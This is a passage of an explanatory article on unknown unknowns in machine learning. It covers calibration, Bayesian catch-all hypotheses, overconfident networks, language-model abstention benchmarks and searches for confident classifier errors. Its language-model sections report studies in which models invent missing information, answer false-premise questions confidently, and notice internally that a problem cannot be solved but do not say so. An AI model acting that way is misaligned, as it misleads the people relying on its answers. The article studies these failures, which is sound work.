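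Even the extra errors don't show that the model leaves something out. If the urn holds 750 red balls and 250 blue ones, the program that expects 900 and 100 will also make about 250 errors in 1,000 draws, though both colours are in its model. Dietterich lists such explicitly incorrect models as a separate problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on machine learning in physics, instead holds that a known unknown becomes effectively unknown when researchers misjudge its impact. By that standard, the miscounted urn contains an unknown unknown.

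The ratio can also look fine when there is a serious gap. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are photographs of white dogs, and the classifier gives every photograph 90% confidence but gets all the white dogs wrong and everything else right. It makes 100 errors, as expected at that confidence, but all of them are on the white dogs, where only 10 would be expected. A model can be calibrated overall and still fail every time on one kind of case, and a reviewer will see this only by checking those cases separately. Lakkaraju and colleagues had such failures in mind, and they assume that the errors they are looking for cluster in particular regions of the data because a bias in the training data produced them. But their definition of a confident error doesn't require clustering, so it also includes the urn's errors.

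Maurer and Bennette are right that many confident errors are not enough to show that a model is defective, but the errors can still do harm. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an arrangement in which a person checks a photograph only if the model is uncertain whether it shows a cat. Under that arrangement, all 250 errors could go undetected, including the 100 expected from the model's confidence. A hospital can plan for those 100, for instance by sending more cases to a doctor, but it won't expect the other 150.

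### "Uncertain is not unknown"

In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of open-world recognition, Boult and colleagues reject low confidence as a way to pick out unfamiliar inputs. They argue that "uncertain is not unknown" and that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to a learning system.

Boult and colleagues argue that two old methods fail for this reason. The first rejects uncertain inputs. With the stream insects, it would reject a blurred photograph of a listed mayfly, which is uncertain but not unknown, and it could accept a new species that looks like a listed stonefly. The second trains an extra "background" or "garbage" category on things nobody is interested in. Dietterich's group could have photographed leaves and twigs and made them the 55th category. The model would then represent leaves, but there would be no particular reason for a worm that nobody had photographed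 to end up in the same category. Researchers have since developed algorithms with provable limits on the risk from unknown classes, but Boult and colleagues consider these insufficient too, especially for deep networks.

### When the missing thing is a measurement

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) uses the phrase in a third way, for cases where the data lack the feature that would separate two categories. Its example is a community health centre that trains a diagnosis program on its own records of patients with coughs and breathlessness. Some of the patients in those records have lung cancer, but the centre can't afford a CT scanner, so its doctors have recorded them as having asthma or pneumonia.

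Lung cancer is an unmodelled situation here, since both the category and the feature are missing. More records of the same kind won't help, because the doctors will go on mislabelling the cancer patients. Zhang and colleagues instead let the program decline cases when its confidence is below a threshold. If it declines too many, it treats this as a sign of a hidden category and spends a limited budget testing new features, such as a CT scan, on some of the patients. A good feature lets the program classify the doubtful cases that really are asthma or pneumonia, and people can then examine the ones that still don't fit.

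Zhang and colleagues assume that high-confidence predictions are safe, which rules out the errors that Lakkaraju and colleagues search for. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the available features are good enough to characterize the errors, but the health centre lacks such features. Zhang and colleagues defend their assumption on the practical grounds that catching confident errors would require an oracle that could give the right diagnosis from the same inadequate data, and usually there isn't one.

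It is still a strong assumption. Suppose the doctors had recorded every cancer patient as having pneumonia, instead of dividing them between pneumonia and asthma. The program could then learn the wrong label with high confidence, and nothing would prompt anyone to try a new feature. Counting confident errors would not reveal the problem either if the centre's own diagnoses were used as the true labels.

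### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and engineers use a similar-looking pair of terms. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation that a model treats as irreducible, like the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn whose contents are known. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more information could reduce, such as not knowing how many of the balls are red. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that the line between the two depends on where the modeller stops refining. For a physicist who tracked every ball, uncertainty about the next colour would be epistemic.

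Developers usually compute epistemic uncertainty by training several versions of a model, or considering many settings of its parameters, and measuring how far the predictions disagree. Epistemic uncertainty computed this way is therefore not the same as unknown unknowns. One standard measure uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. Suppose one version of the diagnosis program gives a patient a 90% chance of influenza and a 10% chance of pneumonia, and another gives the reverse. The average prediction is 50% for each disease, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic. If both versions had given 50% to each disease, the whole bit would have been aleatoric.

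Then the man with the fourth disease comes in. The averaged probability of a disease y is

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + …,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the predictions of the different versions and the weights w add up to 1. Every version has the same list of three diseases, so every version gives the fourth disease a probability of zero, and so does the average, whatever the weights. The versions may disagree about the man, and that can be a useful warning, but their disagreement is about which of the listed diseases he has. They may also all give pneumonia 95%, and then his computed epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. The calculation measures uncertainty between possibilities that the model represents, which is a known unknown.

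Many definitions of epistemic uncertainty cover more than this calculation measures. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes errors in the form of the model, but lists novel scenarios as a further source of uncertainty. *Opportunities for Hybrid Modeling Approaches in Energy Systems optimization* (2025) gives a broad definition, the systematic deviation of a model from the real system, and a narrow one that energy planners use, not knowing the values of uncertain parameters. It also claims that enough data can remove epistemic uncertainty. That is plausible under the narrow definition, but after training on a million more photographs of black dogs, all versions of the cat-and-dog classifier might agree perfectly and still be wrong about white dogs.

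In work on language models, the terms have moved even further from their original meanings. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses an AI judge to sort wrong answers, with instructions that define assertive ones as epistemic and hedged ones as aleatoric. "Epistemic" there means something close to a confident error, with confidence judged by tone instead of by a probability.

Some writers use a separate term for what the calculation misses. Fauriat, whose article discloses that a language model generated its prose, calls doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories *ontological* uncertainty. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), a paper on decision theory, distinguishes misspecification, the possibility that the truth lies outside all of a person's models, from both risk and ambiguity, in which the person hesitates between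 several models. Unmodelled situations belong under ontological uncertainty or misspecification. The leaf does appear in the model's results, as a doubtful insect, though nothing in the output indicates that it's a leaf, so Fauriat goes too far in claiming that whatever a model leaves out "does not appear at all" in its results.

### Unknown to whom?

The designer of the cat-and-dog classifier knows that white dogs exist. Attenberg and colleagues say low-confidence cases are known unknowns because "we" know that we don't know the answer, so they treat the model's confidence as a measure of what people know. It's clearer to consider the model, its designer and the evaluator who checks its output separately.

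| Case | Does the model represent it? | Does the designer know of it? | Would the evaluator notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white dog | No | Yes | Yes, at a glance |
| A leaf among the insects | No | Yes, before putting the system to use | Yes, at a glance |
| Hate speech against data miners | Possibly not | Possibly not | Yes, on reading the page |
| Lung cancer at a centre with no CT scanner | No | No | No |
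| A blue ball from the urn | Yes, at 10% | Yes | Yes |

The designer can deal with white dogs by adding photographs of them. Attenberg and colleagues mention a real case, hate speech against data miners, and note that designers often overlook such cases because they are rare. Paying outsiders to look for them makes sense, since an outsider will recognize them on sight. That wouldn't work for lung cancer, because an outsider without a scanner would make the same mistake as the centre's doctors.

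The person evaluating a classifier may never have met its designer. Lakkaraju and colleagues, like Bansal and Weld, write for people who use someone else's classifier without access to its training data, as courts and hospitals sometimes do. Such an evaluator could spend her whole budget discovering that a classifier fails on white dogs, when the designer could have told her by describing the training photographs in one sentence.

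Knowledge can also get lost within a single project. One of Fauriat's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster failed on a cold morning. Fauriat blames an analysis that gave too little weight to how the seals behave at temperatures outside the range of the data. But the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching because of the cold. The analysis behind the decision to launch missed a danger that the people who had studied the seals knew about.

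## Why a model's own probabilities do not show what it leaves out

The rules of probability do not make a diagnosis program unsure when a patient has a disease missing from its list. The program can follow those rules perfectly and still give 99% to a listed disease that fits the patient badly. A hospital therefore has more need of people who know about dangers the program misses, just as the engineers at Morton Thiokol could object to the Challenger analysis because they knew about a danger it underrated.

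### How a poor explanation gets 99%

Under Bayes' rule, the program starts with a *prior* for each disease, its probability before anyone has examined the patient. It multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability that somebody with that disease would have these symptoms. Then it divides each product by the sum of all the products, so the results add up to 1. Suppose the man with the fourth disease comes in and the numbers are as follows.

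| Disease | Prior | Likelihood of his symptoms | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 98.8% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.00002 | 0.000006 | 1.0% |
| Tuberculosis | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.2% |

Influenza gets about 99% because the other two diseases score even lower, even though only one influenza patient in a thousand has symptoms like his. If all three likelihoods were a million times smaller, influenza would still get 99%, since the factor of a million cancels in the division. Only the sum of the products, 0.000607, reflects how badly the whole list fits, and the program discards it after dividing by it.

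*Evidence and Elimination* (2025), a Bayesian account of how scientists reject theories, defends something like this behaviour. It argues that scientists abandon a theory when the evidence makes a rival overwhelmingly more plausible, not when a single observation does not fit. That is reasonable for physicists, who can keep using a flawed theory while they look for a better one, but it is less reassuring when a patient is about to get the wrong drug.

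More evidence of the same kind can make the model more confident in a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a second, independent set of findings has the same three likelihoods as the first. The probability of influenza then rises from 98.8% to 99.98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a theorem under which, as evidence accumulates, the probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach 0 and the probability of a true one may approach 1, provided the true hypothesis is among those under consideration. If it isn't, the probabilities of the false hypotheses still have to add up to 1, so they can't all approach 0.

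In their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a setting *M-closed* if one of the listed models is true, though nobody knows which, and *M-open* if the truth lies outside the list and nobody can write it down. They also describe an intermediate case, where somebody has a fuller model in mind but uses the list because it is easier to handle. A designer who knows about the fourth disease but leaves it out is roughly in that position. The program does the same calculation in all three settings, so a doctor can't tell from its output which one she is in.

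### Adding "something else" to the list

The obvious repair is to add a fourth entry, "none of the above". Philosophers call this the *catch-all hypothesis*, a name that goes back to Abner Shimony's 1970 essay "Scientific Inference". *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* credits Shimony and Hilary Putnam with the wider idea that a Bayesian should leave room for hypotheses nobody has proposed yet.

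Suppose the designer gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and the three diseases share the other 0.99 in their old proportions. She must also set the likelihood of the man's symptoms if he has something else. If she sets it at 0.1, the catch-all gets 62% and influenza falls to 37%. If she sets it at 0.001, the catch-all gets less than 2% and influenza keeps 97%. The same man would be sent for more tests in the first case and sent home in the second.

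Someone who adds "something else" to a list of diagnoses might justify its prior by looking up how often unlisted diseases have turned up at the hospital. The likelihood is harder to justify, because "something else" covers a new virus, a rare poisoning and a chart that belongs to another patient, and each of these predicts different symptoms. To average over them, she would have to list them and give each a weight, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need a catch-all.

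The statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the post *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Barnard said that probabilities add up to one only if every possibility is included, and that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". His argument favours likelihoods, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. It also shows that the program is wrong to give the man a 99% chance of influenza. The comparison between listed diseases is still sound, provided their own priors and likelihoods are right, because influenza remains 100 times as probable as pneumonia whatever number the designer chooses for the catch-all.

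Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, avoid choosing a number by describing the catch-all with a whole set of probability assignments. In the example, if its likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, its final probability could be anything from 0 to 94%. That is honest, but a doctor can do very little with it. (How the probabilities should change once somebody does name the fourth disease is a separate problem.)

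A more ambitious reply is to start with a list so long that nothing is missing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives every hypothesis H a prior of

2^(−K(H)),

where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses H. A "new" hypothesis then already has a prior, and a simple one gets more than a contrived one: twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable at the start. The treatise claims that this formally solves the problem, because the class already contains "any reasonable hypothesis". As a piece of theory, this is a real answer to Barnard. As a method for hospitals it isn't one, because no program can compute K(H) in general. Any system that people can actually run has to approximate, which means leaving hypotheses out. And even the full list would be a list of hypotheses about the recorded data. At the health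 centre without a CT scanner, it wouldn't supply the missing scan.

### Checking the model against the patient

Statisticians have a different reply, which does without a catch-all. The program can do more than rank its three diseases. It can also generate imaginary patients, and if the real patient looks nothing like them, something is wrong with the model. This is *model checking*, and for the diagnosis program it might go like this:

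1. The statistician chooses a feature of the record, such as the number of days of fever.
2. The program makes up 10,000 patients, picking a disease for each according to the priors and then symptoms according to the disease.
3. She counts how many of them have a fever at least as long as the real patient's.

If only three of the 10,000 do, the model and the patient fit badly, even though the program gives influenza 99%.

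A small discarded sum, such as the 0.000607 in the example, is not enough to justify an alarm, because almost any detailed record is improbable. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 possible records, and if patients were spread evenly over them, each record would have a probability of about 0.001. A sum of 0.0006 would be ordinary in that program but very surprising in one with three yes-or-no facts, which has only eight possible records. The sum is informative only when compared with the sums that ordinary patients get, and that comparison is already a model check.

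However, somebody has to choose which feature to check. If the new disease causes a fever of ordinary length, a check on fever length will miss it. If its distinctive sign is a lost sense of smell and nobody records smell, no check on the records will find it. Checking every feature would produce too many false alarms. A hospital that runs a hundred checks on each patient, each with a 1% false alarm rate, will average about one false alarm per ordinary patient.

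A failed check also shows only that something is wrong, not what. The three in 10,000 could mean a new disease, a broken thermometer or a bad estimate of how long influenza lasts. *Evidence and Elimination* uses two nineteenth-century cases in which astronomers couldn't tell from a failed prediction whether to look for a new planet or a new theory. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted because of an undiscovered planet, Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, but this one needed a lot of fine-tuning and clashed with other evidence. Explaining Mercury's path took a different theory of gravity, which Einstein supplied in 1915.

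### Neural networks far from their data

A neural network that classifies images makes the same division when it converts its raw scores into probabilities. Raw scores of 10, 8 and 7 give the first category 84%, and so do scores of −5, −7 and −8, because only the differences between scores matter. The percentages can therefore be the same whether the network found strong evidence for all three categories or almost none for any. This helps explain why the detector described earlier, which uses the largest raw score, works better than one might expect from such a simple method.

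*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that still returns a value for a picture of a pizza. According to the thesis, larger models and more data reduce overconfidence but don't remove the underlying defect.

The value for the pizza may not be close to 50%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks gives high-confidence predictions for inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Because each unit is linear on either side of zero, a network of them divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw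 score is a linear function of the input.

Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Beyond some point, αx stays in one region for good. The raw scores there change at constant rates, and unless two of the rates are equal, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. Suppose one category scores 2α and the other scores α. The confidence in the first is

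1 / (1 + exp(−α)),

which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Hein and colleagues show that the limit is always 100%.

The theorem assumes that no region gives two categories the same linear part. The researchers who proved it consider this a very weak condition that almost always holds for a normally trained network. Two common repairs don't help. Dividing all the scores by a constant is meant to lower the network's confidence, but with a constant of 10 the example still reaches 99.3%, at α = 50 instead of 5. Rejecting inputs with low confidence misses these inputs because their confidence is high. Some classifiers don't have this problem. In a *radial basis function network*, each unit responds to how close the input is to one training example. Far from all the training examples, every response approaches zero, and each of K categories gets a probability near 1/K.

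The other condition matters more in practice. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly apply to images. It therefore doesn't prove that a classifier will be confident about a pizza, let alone about the man with the fourth disease, whose X-ray may look much like the ones in the records. The radial basis network is no safer for him, because it is uncertain far from its training data and his X-ray isn't far from that data. The theorem does refute the general belief that a network's confidence must fall as inputs become less familiar.

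Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give every class the same probability on random noise, and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. The designers had to choose which kinds of unfamiliar images to train on, but it's encouraging that the training also worked on kinds they hadn't used.

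### Strange images that look likelier than familiar ones

Because classifiers discard the overall probability of the input, a natural remedy is to use a model that estimates it. A *generative model* learns how probable each image is, instead of which label it should get, so a hospital could refuse to diagnose from any X-ray that gets a low value. People had proposed this since the 1990s. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that a model can give higher values to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind it was trained on.

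Researchers trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then tested it on new photographs from the same collection and on pictures of house numbers, scoring the images in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a more probable image. The new photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow favoured the house numbers by an average of about 3,300 bits per image, although it had never seen pictures of that kind. When Glow was trained on pictures of clothes, it scored handwritten digits at 1.833 and clothes at 2.958. Two other types of generative model made the same error. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more probable.

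For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the averages and spread of the pixel values in the two collections. The most likely height in a town is roughly the average. If a coach brings in fifty people of exactly average height, each is more likely, by the town's statistics, than most residents, but nobody would mistake the group for a random sample of the town. House numbers are a little like those passengers because their pixel values vary less than those of the photographs. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a small increase in likelihood on each adds up to an enormous one.

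A test that flagged unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones would catch the house numbers. But a person would have to choose that test, and most people who proposed using generative models as filters looked only for low scores.

### Language models and questions without answers

A language model's probabilities also add up to one, but they are for the next word or piece of a word, so the model can write "I don't know" instead of naming a disease. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so at the right times.

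*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The researchers also had a model propose answers to open questions and then estimate the probability that each was true, with encouraging results. They then trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would know it. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the models struggled to stay calibrated. That weakness is to be expected, because unnoticed gaps are most likely on new kinds of task.

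Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested abstention, which they define broadly: a model can say that it doesn't know, express uncertainty or point out what is wrong with the question. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and sorted the reasons for abstaining into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
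- the answer depends on personal views;
- the background information is incomplete;
- it isn't clear what the person is asking.

In one of their examples, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They made more questions like this by deleting everything before the final question in school mathematics problems. Another language model judged whether each reply counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched people's in 88% of a sample.

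The 20 models, from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, performed very unevenly. On Known Unknowns, a dataset of questions whose answers nobody knows, some were nearly perfect. On MediQ, a dataset of medical questions with details missing, some almost never abstained. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made hardly any difference. Two models given further training to reason step by step abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information.

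Part of this failure seems to come from a habit of answering rather than a lack of relevant information. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the reasoning models' working that were missing from their final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that such models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't say so. Training can change this kind of habit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) names one method in its title, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to write "I don't know" in a fixed form.

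A model's answers about its own knowledge can also depend on how the question is worded. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model answered that it did not know.

### Doubting the answer and doubting the question

A language model's low confidence may reflect a problem with its answer or with the question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether the usual confidence measure, the probability a model gives to the words of its own answer, can be used to distinguish the two. Five small open models were each given up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only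 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A simple classifier that used the models' internal numbers did far better on the second task, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. But Wagner found that a program that used only the words in each question reached 0.87, since the unanswerable questions tended to be philosophical and the others factual. So he repeated the test on questions from Reddit, about half of which, in his sample, had a false premise. On these, a classifier using the internal numbers scored about 0.7, and the models' confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing. The models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones. Telling a model to check the premises didn't fix this, because it then disputed sound premises too, with a false-challenge rate of 57%.

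Confidence did much better, at 0.90, on questions about invented countries, which one of the models answered less confidently. An invented country is easy to recognize as made up. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested inventions that are harder to spot. They built over 60,000 plausible terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept those that never appeared in a huge collection of text. When they asked six small models whether such a thing existed, the models wrongly treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When they asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists, the rate was 33.4%. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed too, though all the models tested are now old.

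Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented term as a hallucination, which is sometimes too strict. For example, one of their terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to levamisole has made a sensible guess at what the words mean.

### Taking the right answer off the list

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to the case of the fourth disease, with current models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from the findings of Arctic research. Each had four possible answers, one of them right, and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". They then made a second version of each question, replacing the right answer with another wrong one. Eight models answered both versions three times. The table gives the share of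 replies in which each model abstained.

| Model | Right answer present | Right answer removed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
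| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

An ideal model would abstain 0% of the time when the answer is present and 100% of the time when it is missing. The average change between the two conditions was 5.05 points, and only the changes for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models. Even for Astra, most abstentions happened whether or not the answer was present. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model notices when the answer is missing.

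When the right answer was among the options, Astra answered 37% of the time and was right in roughly nine out of ten of those cases, so its decisions to answer were usually good. When the right answer was removed, it should always have abstained, but it chose a wrong option 26% of the time. Perhaps it was often picking the most plausible option instead of recalling the finding and looking for it among the options. If so, it was behaving like the program with three diseases, even though it could have abstained.

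This result has limitations. "I abstain" is not quite the same as "none of these is right", and people who take multiple-choice tests also learn to choose the nearest option. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed even a sample, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. The result also may not apply when a doctor describes a patient in her own words, without offering four options.

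### Gaps that leave no mark on the question

For some questions in these tests, nobody knows the answer. People have usually written this down, so a model can learn it like any other fact. These questions are known unknowns, and the old models already handled them well. A missing weight is harder, but everything needed to notice it is in the question. To reject a false premise or an invented term, a model has to know enough about the subject to see that something is wrong. In each case, though, the person who wrote the test knew what was wrong with the question.

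*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes that AbstentionBench sorts questions into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. These labels mostly describe the question, not the model. A question that has a good answer but lies outside everything a model has learned still counts as answerable, and its wording may not suggest caution. Even questions about things that may have changed give a hint, since a model can learn roughly when its training data ends and be careful with anything about "the latest" of something.

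A doctor could describe one of the first COVID-19 patients, with a fever, a dry cough and shadows on both lungs, to a language model trained only on text from before December 2019. The question would have no false premise, no missing detail of the usual kind and nothing that sounds out of date. Influenza or another viral pneumonia would be a sensible answer, and high confidence in it would fit all the cases in the training data. The doctors in Wuhan realized they were dealing with something else because tests for the known viruses came back negative and several patients had links to the same market.

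## Searching for confident errors with people and algorithms

The doctors in Wuhan noticed a problem because laboratory tests contradicted the obvious diagnosis. Many automated systems make mistakes without any such evidence to reveal them. When a bank's program misses a fraudulent card payment, the customer usually complains. But when a program that screens web pages for advertisers passes a racist page as harmless, the advertisement appears next to it and the firm may never find out. Somebody has to look for such mistakes, and the confident ones are the hardest to find because the program's output gives no reason to check them.

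The simplest search is to check pages at random. Attenberg and colleagues show how little this finds when the target is rare. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the classifier misses about one of them. To find that page, people have to read all 20,000, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

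*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) compares the cost of two ways to sort websites by suitability for children. A student intern sorted 200 sites an hour for $15, while workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, sorted 2,500 an hour for $12. At those rates, finding one missed hate speech page costs $1,500 with the intern or $96 with the online workers. The online workers' labels need checking, though. One worker rated about 99% of the pornographic sites as suitable for everyone.

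Unusual kinds of hate speech are much rarer than hate speech in general, so finding them would cost far more than $96. If hatred of data miners made up a thousandth of hate speech, and the classifier missed every such page, people would have to read about a million pages for each one they found. Checking the pages where the classifier is least confident turns up more errors per hour, and developers often choose new training examples that way, but it steers people away from confident errors.

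### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to search the web for pages that the classifier would get wrong. Their first design offered a cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had misjudged. Trusted people took from a few minutes to a few hours to decide which pages those were, so players couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

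The next version showed players the classifier's verdict immediately. The team wanted hateful pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, but players soon noticed that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful were much easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The team then split the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed and another for harmless pages that it flagged, so the software could immediately reject a submission of the wrong type.

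Finally, the team made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned less. Players also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier had judged correctly but with low confidence.

For comparison, the team used stratified sampling, dividing the range of confidence into equal bands and checking the same number of random pages from each. This finds more errors than plain random checking because it includes more of the doubtful pages. For hate speech, 9% of the stratified sample were errors, compared with 27% of the players' submissions. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%.

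These percentages don't show which method is more efficient. Players could see the classifier's verdict before they submitted a page, so the 27% leaves out pages they looked at and discarded. Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for the stratified sample are also somewhat arbitrary, since checking more low-confidence pages would have raised them. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the game. In a quarter of the errors players found, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample were near misses.

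To check whether the players' discoveries were just oddities, the team trained a new model on them to distinguish the offensive pages that the classifier had missed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The model did well on new pages from the players, so the errors had something in common. It did badly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the players' pages, so the two searches had apparently reached different parts of the web.

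Some of this consistency may have come from the players. Ipeirotis reports that once people found a hole they kept probing it, for example with pornography in several languages. In his slides, the reward is therefore lower for a confident error in an area where the team already expected errors. The gap between payments appears to be wider in a 2015 journal version of *Beat the Machine*. *So You’ve Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?* (Provost, 2017) cites that version and gives the payments as a dollar for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent for a page that the machine already knows about.

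Using the errors is harder than finding them. Ipeirotis says his team could not add them to the existing classifier without making it worse. Attenberg and colleagues compare this to fitting a straight line through points. If somebody copies the few strangest points many times, the line shifts towards them and fits the rest badly. The firm still learns where not to trust the classifier and can send those pages to a person.

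Players need some idea of what to look for, so knowledge of the subject helps. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a later project on misconduct in financial institutions, where the data contained past cases. His team asked financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

In the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, people don't have to think of anything. An algorithm picks the cases and a person, acting as the oracle, only supplies the true labels. For the cat-and-dog classifier, with "cat" as the critical class, it works like this:

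1. The evaluator collects every test photograph that the classifier labelled as a cat with confidence above a threshold, which the experiments set at 0.65.
2. One algorithm sorts these photographs into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Another algorithm picks a group, draws a random photograph from it and asks the oracle what it shows.
4. The answer affects which group the algorithm picks next, and the search goes on until the budget runs out.

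The algorithm tries to collect as much utility as it can, where checking a photograph x has the utility

u(x) = 1 − γ × cost(x) if x is a confident error, and −γ × cost(x) if it isn't.

The experiments used γ = 0.2 and gave every photograph a cost of 1. Finding a dog among the photographs labelled as cats therefore earned 0.8, while finding a real cat lost 0.2. For texts, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest.

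Each group has a short, readable description made up of conditions such as the presence of a white patch. The grouping algorithm favors descriptions whose photographs resemble one another, in features and in confidence, and differ from those in other groups. Finding the best set of descriptions would take far too long, so it uses a *greedy* method, which makes the best immediate choice at each step. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the groups with random groups of the same sizes, using entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread. Entropy is 3 bits when the errors are spread evenly over eight groups and 0 when they are all in one. The algorithm's groups had an entropy 32 to 37% lower than the random ones, so they concentrated the errors, though not completely.

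Choosing between the groups is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. He wants to play the best machine, but he has to spend some money finding out which one it is. After checking each group once, the algorithm always picks the group i with the largest value of

ū(i) + √(2 log N / N(i)),

where ū(i) is the group's average utility so far, N(i) is the number of checks in it and N is the number of checks in all the groups. The second term favours groups that the algorithm has hardly tried. Suppose that after 50 checks one group has had 25 of them, with an average utility of 0.5, and another has had only 4, with an average of 0.3. The first group's value is about 1.06 and the second's is about 1.70, so the algorithm tries the second group again.

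The algorithm never checks the same photograph twice, so a group shrinks as it is searched, unlike a slot machine, whose odds stay the same however often somebody plays it. If a group had ten white dogs and the oracle has already seen nine, the old successes are a poor guide to what remains. The algorithm therefore discounts old results, in ū(i) as well as in the counts, by how much the group has shrunk since. A result from when the group had 80 unchecked photographs counts half once only 40 are left.

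Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections, with enough budget to check 20% of the confident predictions in each:

- 10,000 sentences giving opinions of films, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative;
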